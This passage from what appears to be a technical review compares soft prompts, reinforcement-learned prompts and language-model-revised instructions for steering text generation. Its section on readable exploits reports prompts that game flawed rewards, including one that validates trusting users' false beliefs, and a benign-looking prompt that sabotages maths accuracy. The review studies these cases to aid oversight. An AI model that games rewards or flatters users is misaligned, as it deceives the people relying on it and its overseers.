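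Suppose the soft prompt is a single number s, and the model can continue only with "orbit", which has a logit of s and a reward of 1, or "budget", which has a logit of 0 and a reward of 0. At s = 0, each word has a probability of 0.5, and the gradient of log p("orbit") with respect to s is 0.5. The expected gradient is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a gradient ascent step increases s and makes "orbit" more likely.

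At s = −4, however, "orbit" has a probability of 1.8%, so about 55 of every 56 samples earn no reward and contribute nothing to the update. Backpropagation makes good use of a rewarded text, but it doesn't help if the frozen model almost never generates one.

Subtracting a constant b from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and E[∇log p] is therefore zero. It can also greatly reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. With b = 0.5 and s = 0, a sample of "orbit" gives (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25 and a sample of "budget" gives (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so either sample alone gives the exact gradient.

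Unlike a discrete prompt, a soft prompt requires access to the inside of the model. Training one requires the model's weights, enough memory for a backward pass, and software that accepts vectors as input. A service that accepts only text can't use the trained vectors. The vectors are also specific to one model, whereas anyone can try a discrete prompt such as "comet asteroid spaceship" on another.

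In return, each sampled text shows how to change all 20,480 numbers at once. Training also doesn't have to start with an untrained generator that writes gibberish, and any entropy bonus or KL penalty can apply to the text itself, not only to the prompt.

### TOLE: a reward for every token

In *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) use policy gradient to train soft prompts that control sentiment, toxicity and combinations of attributes. Their method, TOLE, steers a frozen GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) with vectors from the same kind of LSTM that DisCup uses. They report that 0.003% of the parameters are trainable. That is only about 23,000 parameters, so the figure probably counts the finished vectors but not the LSTM.

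Most earlier methods give a whole text one reward, even if it begins with a complaint and ends with praise. TOLE rewards each token according to how much it changes a classifier's estimate that the text has the wanted attribute a:

r_t = f( p(a | y₁…y_t) − p(a | y₁…y_{t−1}) )

Here f is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier gives "The food was" a 0.5 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.2 after "cold", then rises to 0.4 after "but" and 0.9 after "delicious". Applying f to the changes of −0.3, +0.2 and +0.5 gives rewards of 0.43, 0.55 and 0.62.

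The reward is based on Bayes' rule, which implies that steering should multiply a token's original probability by the ratio of the classifier's estimate after the token to its estimate before it. TOLE uses the difference instead of the ratio. Before the sigmoid is applied, the differences add up to the total change in the classifier's estimate, here 0.4, so they divide a whole-text reward among the tokens. However, each token's update uses only that token's reward, so "But" gets no credit for making "delicious" possible.

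TOLE also adds noise to the rewards to keep the prompt from overfitting to the classifier. It divides the collected rewards into bands with equal numbers of tokens, then randomly shifts each reward within its band. This removes small differences between tokens while preserving clear ones. Without this step, both control and variety declined during training. The update also includes an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. Raising the KL penalty made the text more fluent but slightly weakened control, as expected from the trade-off described earlier.

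For the sentiment test, the model continued 10,000 openings from web pages. Half were neutral, and the rest leaned towards one sentiment, which the method had to reverse. The table gives the percentage of texts with the requested sentiment. "Dist-3" is the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to the number of words, so a higher figure means more varied text.

| Method | Negative opening to positive text | Neutral to positive | Positive opening to negative text | Neutral to negative | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
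|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 8.7 | 52.7 | 10.3 | 61.0 | 122.4 | 0.90 |
| GeDi | 26.8 | 86.0 | 60.4 | 91.3 | 138.3 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary soft prompt | 40.9 | 78.1 | 49.3 | 73.2 | 39.6 | 0.73 |
| DisCup | 65.0 | 95.0 | 68.8 | 93.6 | 47.2 | 0.77 |
| PPO, all weights | 43.1 | 94.1 | 68.1 | 95.0 | 18.3 | 0.71 |
| Quark, all weights | 47.3 | 95.5 | 70.5 | 96.7 | 16.9 | 0.75 |
| TOLE | 69.4 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 98.0 | 17.1 | 0.75 |

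The ordinary soft prompt was trained to imitate film reviews. Quark, another reinforcement-learning method, trains the model to write text for a given level of reward. The DisCup row comes from Zhang and Song's own paper, because Li and colleagues list a weaker version of DisCup that lacks one of its two losses. At turning negative openings positive, TOLE leads the weaker version by 19 points and the full version by 4.

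TOLE controls the output much better than PPLM and GeDi, especially when the opening text runs against the target attribute. Its advantage in fluency is harder to judge. The control scores for PPLM, GeDi and the ordinary soft prompt are identical to those Zhang and Song published two years earlier, so Li and colleagues apparently copied them and ran only the reinforcement-learning methods themselves. Perplexity is 17 to 18 in the new runs and about 40 or more in the old ones, but different sampling settings could explain part of that gap.

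Different classifiers supplied the reward and judged the texts, which is an improvement on the 2021 experiment. But both were trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews, so they may share some weaknesses. Five students also scored texts from 0 to 10, which is a useful check on the classifier. For correct sentiment, they gave TOLE 8.2 and GeDi 7.8, a much smaller difference than the classifier found. For fluency, they gave TOLE 7.0 and GeDi 4.9.

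TOLE also beat PPO, which adjusted every weight in the model. This seems partly due to TOLE's finer reward, since it learned much more slowly when Li and colleagues gave it one reward per text.

The toxicity score for each opening was that of the most toxic of 25 continuations. The average was 0.206 with TOLE, 0.363 with GeDi and 0.520 with PPLM, compared with 0.527 without steering. TOLE's perplexity was 15.5 and GeDi's was 60.0. On openings from a creative-writing collection, however, GeDi was less likely than TOLE to produce any toxic text (5% against 8%).

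In the experiment closest to topic control, the task was to generate restaurant reviews with a given sentiment and type of food (American, Mexican or Asian). A small extra network weighted each classifier's reward at each token. TOLE's texts had the right food in 86.3% of cases and the right sentiment in 91.3%. For GeDi, the figures were 51.4% and 99.5%, with a perplexity of 617.

Reward alone was not enough to find these topics because the base GPT-2 couldn't write suitable sentences to reward. The example with s = −4 has the same problem. Li and colleagues therefore trained on labelled reviews first. Some of the resulting text is poor despite the high scores. One sample meant to praise a Mexican restaurant contains "you 'll realize your face tremb for making a burrito place".

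### Training the vectors without reinforcement learning

If labelled texts are available, the vectors can be trained to make the frozen model predict them. *Tailor* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trained 128 vectors for each attribute on 30,000 restaurant reviews, using the smallest GPT-2. Each vector has 768 numbers, so each attribute needs 128 × 768 = 98,304, or 0.08% of the model's parameter count.

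A classifier found the requested type of food in 83.9% of Tailor's texts, compared with 60.6% for PPLM and 99.8% for GeDi. Tailor beat GeDi only on sentiment, by 93.8% to 87.4%, although the paper describes Tailor as better than both at control. Tailor's text was far more predictable, with a perplexity of about 46 on both food and sentiment. On food, PPLM's perplexity was 105 and GeDi's was 278.

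Prompts trained separately can also be combined. When Yang and colleagues placed a sentiment prompt and a food prompt one after the other, the one closer to the opening had more influence. Masking each prompt from the other and numbering their positions separately removed this effect. Adding another 128 trained vectors to connect the two prompts gave the best results, with the correct sentiment 93.0% of the time and the correct food 81.3% of the time.

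Li and colleagues report only 80.7% and 68.7% for Tailor in their test, where TOLE led by 11 and 18 points. If Tailor's original figures are more reliable, TOLE leads by only 5 points on food and has no lead on sentiment. The two tests used different classifiers and partly different openings, so we can't determine from either comparison how much the reward contributed.

A drawback of imitating texts is that the vectors learn everything the texts have in common. In Zhang and Song's test, an ordinary soft prompt trained on film reviews led to film-related words in about 63% of the generated texts, whatever the opening was about. DisCup reduced this to about 3%.

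DisCup takes sentences from the film reviews but ignores their labels. At each position, it collects the frozen model's most probable next tokens, and a classifier scores the sentence with each candidate added. After "The music sounds", for example, "great" scores 0.97 for positive sentiment and "boring" scores 0.05. One loss then makes the high-scoring candidates more likely, and a second, called unlikelihood, makes the low-scoring ones less likely. Adding the unlikelihood loss improved control by about 3 points on neutral openings and by 8 to 15 on opposed ones.

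DisCup does much the same reweighting that decoding-time methods do at every token, but does it during training and stores the effect in about ten vectors. On GPT-2 large, DisCup took 0.94 seconds to write 20 tokens, compared with 0.78 seconds without steering, 1.86 with GeDi and 37.39 with PPLM.

DisCup doesn't need reinforcement learning because it looks only one token ahead. The classifier can score every candidate for the next token, so training can add up their contributions exactly, without sampling or delayed reward. TOLE scores between 2 and 4 points higher than the full version of DisCup on all four sentiment tasks. This gap therefore roughly measures what reinforcement learning added, though the figures come from two separate papers.

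*Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2022) provides the best comparison for topics. It jointly trains prefixes made of keys and values in every layer, using two losses like those of GeDi's guide, with a weight of 0.8 on predicting the text and 0.2 on identifying its topic. The second loss makes a text about sport likely with the sport prefix and unlikely with the others. The frozen model then writes the text itself using only one prefix, whereas GeDi's guide only steers another model.

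The test used the four news topics that GeDi's guide was trained on and the same 20 openings as the 2021 experiment, such as "In summary". Qian and colleagues trained the topic classifier on a separate half of the data.

| Method | On topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 medium | 25.0% | 14.1 |
| Written sentence naming the topic | 69.7% | 15.4 |
| GeDi | 96.4% | 119.1 |
| Prefixes trained separately | 85.5% | 24.3 |
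| Prefixes trained together | 91.6% | 22.7 |
| Trained together, 24 examples per topic | 81.5% | 56.3 |

As in 2021, a learned prompt gives much more predictable text than GeDi. This time GeDi is slightly more accurate, on topics for which its guide works well. Qian and colleagues ran GeDi with an exponent ω of 150, five times the value in Krause and colleagues' main experiments, which may explain some of its high perplexity. When people compared the texts, they chose GeDi's as the best match for the topic 49% of the time and the prefix's 34%. They preferred the prefix's language 54% of the time and GeDi's 17%.

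Training the prefixes together matters more when there are many topics. With 14 topics from an encyclopedia, accuracy was 90.3% for prefixes trained together and 56.5% for prefixes trained separately. Training on labelled texts and contrasting the topics can thus produce strong control without a reward. The method also needs few labels, although with only 24 per topic the text became noticeably less predictable.

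A classifier can supply a gradient even when there are no labelled texts for the prompt to imitate. *Plug and Play with Prompts* (Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaces each generated token with a weighted average of all token embeddings, as PPLM does when it uses a classifier. It first divides the logits by a small number called the temperature, so that nearly all the weight falls on one token. With logits of 2, 1 and −1 and a temperature of 0.1, the first token gets more than 99.99% of the weight. The average is then close to a real token's embedding but still changes smoothly with the prompt, so the gradient can pass from the classifier back through the whole generated text to the prompt.

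The resulting gradient is less noisy than a policy gradient but only approximate. Computing it requires access to the classifier's internals and a classifier with the same vocabulary as the frozen model. A second loss keeps the next-token probabilities close to those of the model without the prompt. When Ajwani and colleagues left this loss out of a sentiment test, perplexity rose from 25 to 60 and accuracy fell from 61% to 35%. Evidently, text that gets the intended label from the training classifier doesn't always get it from another one.

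With 30 vectors, 480 training openings and one sample per opening, the method produced text with much lower perplexity than GeDi's on all four tasks (two kinds of sentiment, formality and toxicity), but GeDi had better control on three. The paper's headline results are higher, at 92.7% on the first sentiment task, because they use the best of three samples.

Ajwani and colleagues say they chose the best sample by perplexity and diversity, which wouldn't obviously improve the sentiment. But the gain is about what choosing for sentiment would produce, since if each sample succeeds 61% of the time, at least one of three succeeds 94% of the time. The single-sample figures are therefore safer to compare with GeDi.

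### Rewards for correct answers

A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem returns 1 or 0 and provides no gradient. It can't score individual tokens, as DisCup's classifier does, or take averaged embeddings as input. The vectors can be trained either to imitate worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. *How You Begin is How You Reason*, from May 2026, tries both.

The paper calls its vectors prefixes, but they enter only at the input. The main experiments use two prefixes of 32 vectors each. The largest model tested is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers each. On this model, reinforcement learning trains only 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers, or about 0.003% of the model's parameter count.

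The method, called IMAX, also trains a small classifier on top of the frozen model, but by supervised learning, to recognise which prefix led to a given answer. The total reward is the reward for correctness plus 0.01 times the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the right prefix, so it is higher when the prefixes lead to recognisably different solutions. The prefixes start as the embeddings of written instructions, one about setting up equations and the other about splitting a problem into cases.

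For each problem and prefix, the model generates a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a correct answer among mostly wrong ones gets a large positive weight in the update. If only the correctness reward applies and all the answers are wrong, they provide no training signal for the prefix.

The table shows the percentage of sampled answers that were correct on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

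| | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 32.85 | 30.00 | 33.65 |
| With the starting instructions | 34.35 | 27.50 | 33.60 |
| Prefixes, reward for correctness | 34.80 | 43.45 | 40.20 |
| Prefixes, IMAX | 42.30 | 50.45 | 41.00 |
| All weights trained | 47.55 | 59.80 | 65.30 |

The instructions made little difference until training changed their vectors. IMAX then achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from full training on the two smaller models, but only about a quarter on the largest. It took a third to a sixth of the computing time of full training. The gap narrows when only one of four attempts has to be correct. By that measure, IMAX and full training both scored 69.2% on the 4-billion-parameter model.

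It is less clear how much the reward for different solutions contributes. On the smallest model, it appears to add 7.5 points. But a single prefix scored 40.3%, well above the two prefixes trained for correctness alone, even though the reward does nothing when there is only one prefix. Differences of several points may therefore come from chance variation between training runs.

Some of the paper's claims also don't match its tables. According to the text, plain GRPO prefixes raise the smallest model's success on the AMC benchmark from 46.04% to 69.22%, but the table lists the frozen model at 68.22%. The abstract reports gains of up to 10.57 points in average correctness over standard training, but the largest gain in the tables from adding the diversity reward is 8.1 points.

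The comparison with imitation is the most useful result for judging reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the smallest model got 28.5% of answers right with a prefix trained on worked solutions, which is worse than the frozen model alone. With the single prefix trained by reward, it got 40.3%. On easier school problems, it scored 58.4% with the imitation prefix and 64.3% with the reward prefix. This may be because worked solutions push the model towards a style of reasoning it handles badly, whereas a reward reinforces correct solutions the model found in its own way.

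## Can people read a learned prompt, and would a written instruction do as well?

Whether people can read a learned prompt depends on how it was found. Reinforcement learning over tokens often produces typeable strings that make no sense to people, and there is still no reliable way to turn a soft prompt's vectors into words. Newer optimisers have a language model write and revise the prompt, which produces readable instructions that often work very well. Even an ordinary written instruction is hard to beat on models trained to follow instructions.

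Being able to read a prompt matters to anyone who has to check a deployed system, because the prompt helps determine how the system behaves. It matters more when an optimiser has tuned the prompt to a score, since the prompt can raise that score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. In the 2021 experiment, readers could see from the words "legal space religion and space" that the legal prompt had gone wrong. They couldn't have seen the same fault by reading a soft prompt, which is a table of numbers. However, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that people who can inspect a prompt may still struggle to anticipate how a small change in its text will alter the model's behaviour.

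### RLPrompt, the successor to the 2021 method

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) kept soft Q-learning but changed the prompt generator from a network with random starting weights to a frozen distilled GPT-2. A small trainable network in front of GPT-2's output layer expands the model's 768 hidden numbers to 2,048 and reduces them to 768 again, which takes about 2 × 768 × 2,048 = 3.1 million weights. The output layer then turns the result into probabilities for the next prompt token. Training needs no noisy texts, because the generator learns only from prompts it has just generated.

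The rewards need careful scaling because some inputs are easier than others. One task is to rewrite a negative customer review as a positive one. Some sentences need only a word or two changed, so almost any prompt gets a high reward on them. Deng and colleagues therefore compare each prompt z only with other prompts for the same input x:

z-score(z, x) = [ R(z, x) − mean of R for x ] / (standard deviation of R for x)

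Suppose three prompts get rewards of 90, 80 and 70 on an easy sentence, and three others get 30, 20 and 10 on a hard one. Without normalisation, the worst prompt for the easy sentence looks better than the best prompt for the hard one. Normalisation turns the rewards into 1.22, 0 and −1.22 for both sentences. Training without normalisation collapsed easily until the researchers tuned the reward scale by hand, and even then it was less stable.

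In classification, if the reward is just the probability of the right label, the generator may find a prompt that makes the model give the same label to every input. To prevent this, RLPrompt bases the reward on the right label's probability minus that of the most probable wrong label. It multiplies this difference by 200 if the model's answer is right and by 180 if it is wrong. With two labels, for example, the reward is 0.4 × 200 = 80 if the right label has a probability of 70%, and −0.4 × 180 = −72 if it has a probability of 30%. This reward led to good prompts more consistently.

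For the main classification test, the generator had 16 labelled examples per class and wrote prompts for RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in blanks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Average of seven datasets | News topics only |
|---|---|---|
| RLPrompt, 5 tokens | 75.8 | 80.2 |
| Labelled examples in the prompt | 72.2 | 74.9 |
| All weights trained | 69.5 | 84.9 |
| Soft prompt, 5 vectors | 69.2 | 82.6 |
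| Short hand-written prompt | 68.6 | 76.9 |
| Written task description | 66.7 | 54.8 |

The paper reports an average of 58.5 for the written descriptions, but their individual results average 66.7. On news topics, soft prompts and full training both did better than RLPrompt. RLPrompt's advantage comes from the other six datasets, which are all about sentiment. The hand-written prompts were also minimal. For reviews, they were just "It was" and a blank for the model to fill.

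Rewriting reviews is closer to steering, because the frozen model produces free text. The main score multiplies ratings for preserved content, correct sentiment and fluency. With GPT-2 XL, the learned prompts scored 61.4 and three hand-written ones averaged 53.4, though the three varied widely. A GPT-2 with all its weights trained scored 59.6. Human ratings were closer, at 4.63 out of 5 for the learned prompts, 4.49 for the hand-written ones and 4.72 for the trained model. RLPrompt's tests don't include writing about a requested topic, so they extend the 2021 method without replicating its main result.

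### Prompts that work but make no sense

One of RLPrompt's prompts for changing the sentiment of a review is "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Another, "imentariesariesaryary", lets RoBERTa-large sort news articles by topic with 80% accuracy. Others contain words obviously related to the task, such as "absolutely" for judging sentiment and "News" for sorting articles.

Deng and colleagues also tried to make the prompts readable by restricting the generator to GPT-2's 20 most probable tokens at each step. This produced prompts like "I love my life (", but the score for preserving a review's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4.

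Learned prompts may be gibberish because of how researchers pose the search. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that finding a prompt from the answer it should produce is an ill-posed problem. Many prompts can produce the same answer, and an optimiser that scores only the answer does not favour readable ones. Their method treats the search as Bayesian inference, which also accounts for how plausible a prompt is to begin with. They report prompts that are both readable and effective, so the loss in RLPrompt's test may partly come from its crude way of enforcing fluency.

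Even nonsensical prompts can work on models other than the one they were learned with. On a sentiment test, two-token prompts learned with RoBERTa-base reached 88.2% on that model and 89.9% on RoBERTa-large. Prompts learned with GPT-2 medium reached 90.5% on RoBERTa-large, almost the same as the 90.7% for prompts learned with RoBERTa-large itself, although the two models process text differently. Prompts transferred less well to smaller models, and those learned with RoBERTa-large dropped to 76.8% on a distilled RoBERTa.

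Someone could therefore save compute by learning a prompt on a small model and using it on a larger one. But when Deng and colleagues tried this for rewriting reviews, hand-written prompts generally did better than transferred ones on the two largest GPT-2 models.

### What a soft prompt's vectors contain

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, analysed what soft prompts learn. Their method used reinforcement learning only indirectly, through a teacher model whose weights had been trained with it. They collected the teacher's correct answers and trained the prompt's 256 vectors to make the original, frozen model predict them.

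The vectors recovered at least 90% of the teacher's improvement in 22 of 23 settings across mathematics, coding and multi-step computer tasks. On a 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, they raised the mathematics score from 76.5% to 89.7%, close to the teacher's 90.2%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the training checkpoints that did best on the test questions.

Imitating solutions worked much better here than for the small model in the previous section. This may be because the solutions now came from a retrained version of the same model, so they suited its way of reasoning.

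The obvious way to read a soft prompt, replacing each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest, reveals almost nothing about what the prompt has learned. The vectors started as embeddings of randomly chosen tokens, and after training, 84% to 100% of them were still nearest to their starting token in each of six models. The lookup therefore mostly returns the random starting words, even though the vectors in five of the models had moved far from them, with a median cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.34 (1 means the same direction).

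The soft prompt's effect on GPT-OSS's output was easier to describe. It made "But" and "Check" more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely, so the model checked intermediate results before moving on, as the teacher does. The prompt also reduced the KL divergence between the teacher's next-token probabilities and the frozen model's by 86.8%, from 0.225 to 0.030.

Zhang and colleagues tested written instructions to "check your work" in the same position as the vectors. The best one closed only 2.1% of the gap, and a neutral instruction to read the problem carefully closed 1.1%. If the vectors simply meant "check your work", the written version should have had a similar effect.

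These results cover one model and one subject, and the researchers describe no attempt to optimise the instructions' wording. The measure also depends on matching the teacher's word choices, so an instruction could improve the answers without closing much of the gap.

The soft prompt also seems to work differently from a message that the model reads once, because most of its influence comes while the model is writing the answer. When only the tokens of the answer could attend to the soft prompt, 80% of its effect remained, compared with 33% when only the tokens of the input could.

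### Translating vectors into words

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained soft prompts of 20 vectors for hundreds of tasks on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. They then trained a copy of that model to produce each task's written description from its vectors.

The translations were tested as prompts for tasks that the translator hadn't trained on. Their answers scored 0.22 on ROUGE-L on average, compared with 0.70 for the original soft prompts, so the translations retained about 32% of the performance. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, and 25% did at least as well as the real task description.

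The translator accounts for only part of the gap, since the real descriptions also scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. ROUGE-L rewards matching wording, so much of a soft prompt's lead may come from having learned the exact form of the expected answers, which a short description doesn't convey.

A fluent translation can also be completely wrong. One soft prompt was used to rate film reviews on five levels from "terrible" to "great", but its translation described the task as sorting texts into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO". Someone reading only the translation could not tell it was wrong.

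Even a correct translation has limited use for finding exploits, because Kongsomjit and colleagues trained the translator to describe the task, not how the soft prompt solves it. A prompt that produces text a topic classifier mislabels as being about space could get the same description as one that produces text actually about space.

### Are plain instructions enough?

A learned prompt works clearly better than a written instruction on models that haven't been trained to follow instructions. With GPT-2 medium, Qian and colleagues' trained prefixes kept far more texts on topic than a written sentence naming the topic did.

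In an early result for chat models, Lorandi and Belz found that Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, reached 55.6% on topic control with a plain instruction, compared with 84.0% for GeDi. Adding two worked examples to the prompt lowered the score to 51.1%. On sentiment, the plain instruction reached 90.7%, almost the same as GeDi's 91.2%.

The topic labels may explain part of this difference. GeDi's guide and the classifiers were all trained on the AG News categories, but the name "World" alone doesn't define that category for a chat model. These scores are also poor evidence of how well current models follow instructions.

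*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with methods that steer a model from inside. The tests used the instruction-trained 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. The model had to answer an ordinary request while bringing in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the request and how fluent it was.

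The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5.

| Method | 2 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, trained changes to hidden states | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA, small trained changes to weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained vector per concept | 0.57 | 0.52 |
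| Difference between average hidden states | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks hidden states down into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Steering with it means strengthening the feature for the desired concept.

Prompts scored highest by a wide margin on the larger model and tied with LoReFT on the smaller one. A language model wrote the prompt for each concept, so the prompts were more elaborate than a bare topic name. Only the prompts did much better on the larger model, probably because it follows instructions better.

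The result for sparse autoencoders depends on choosing the right feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with a supervised method and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original results.

### Instructions that a language model revises

Optimisation can also start from a written instruction. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple instruction and runs the system on a few examples. A language model then rewrites the instruction based on the record of each run, including the reasoning and any error messages. If the new version scores higher on the same examples, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool of candidates.

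GEPA chooses which candidate to revise at random from those that have the top score on at least one example, and it favours those that do so on many. An instruction that solves an unusual case can therefore be kept and contribute to later versions, even if its average score isn't the best.

Unlike the 2021 generator, which learned only from a score, GEPA's language model can see why a prompt failed, so each trial teaches it more. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which trained the weights of the same model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3:

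| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Delegating work without revealing private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
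| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks and used an average of about 3,900 trial runs per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. Its largest gains were on tasks that involve searching documents, where an instruction can spell out a procedure. One of its prompts instructs the model to search for what the first document left out instead of rephrasing the question. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, where good reasoning habits may be harder to put into words. The comparison doesn't include soft prompts or RLPrompt.

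The revised instructions also transfer between models. Instructions developed with the smaller Qwen3 model raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for instructions developed on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

The starting instruction matters, however. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started GEPA with a defective instruction on a set of school mathematics problems. GEPA failed to repair it and lowered accuracy from 23.8% to 13.5%.

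Some optimisers produce prompts that are readable but tedious to maintain because of their length. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) found that TextGrad, which revises prompts using written criticism, made them up to 14.7 times as long as the originals. Their own method, which compares the outputs of two prompts and rewrites the prompt with the worse output, made them 4.7 times as long. It met the requirements of a difficult instruction-following test in 82.4% of cases, compared with 84.5% for TextGrad.

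### Does a readable prompt reveal an exploit?

When a language model writes the prompt, the prompt often states explicitly how to exploit a flawed reward. Biddulph and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. One reward favoured agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users but not with those of sceptical users. GEPA's prompt instructed the model to check the user's history, then validate the beliefs of people who had followed advice blindly and debunk those of people who checked facts. Models trained on the same reward by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned this distinction in their visible reasoning.

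When an exploit is readable, people can also delete the instructions behind it. Doing so generally reduced the exploitation and kept the legitimate improvements, although in a few cases leftover wording still caused some of the bad behaviour. The method also misses anything the model already does without instructions, because the optimised prompt doesn't need to include it. In two of the three settings, no prompt reached as high a reward as reinforcement learning, so the prompts may have left out some of what the trained models had learned.

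Exploitation also occurs with rewards that have no deliberate flaws. Singhal and colleagues had a language model look for prompts that gamed the evaluation criteria instead of meeting them. It flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's.

A harmful prompt can also look harmless. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal to search for a prompt that made GPT-5 mini worse at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt kept the original task and answer format but added trivia, including that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number. Every sentence of the prompt is easy to understand, but few readers would have predicted its effect, which is the difficulty Wahi describes.

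### Which option suits which task and kind of access?

The choice depends partly on the user's access to the model. Written prompts and instructions revised by GEPA work through an ordinary text interface. RLPrompt's discrete prompts also work that way after training, but finding them takes far more trials. For classification with five-token prompts, RLPrompt generated 16 prompts at each of 12,000 training steps, or 192,000 in total.

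| Option | Access needed | Where the evidence favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain written instruction | Text interface | Bringing a concept into answers from instruction-trained models |
| Instruction revised by a language model | Text interface, scored examples | Document search, privacy-conscious delegation, precise instructions |
| Discrete prompt from reinforcement learning | Text interface, a reward, very many trials | Topic control with distilled GPT-2; sentiment classification and rewriting with older models |
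| Soft prompt or prefix | Weights, vector input | Topic control with GPT-2; mathematics, coding and multi-step computer tasks |
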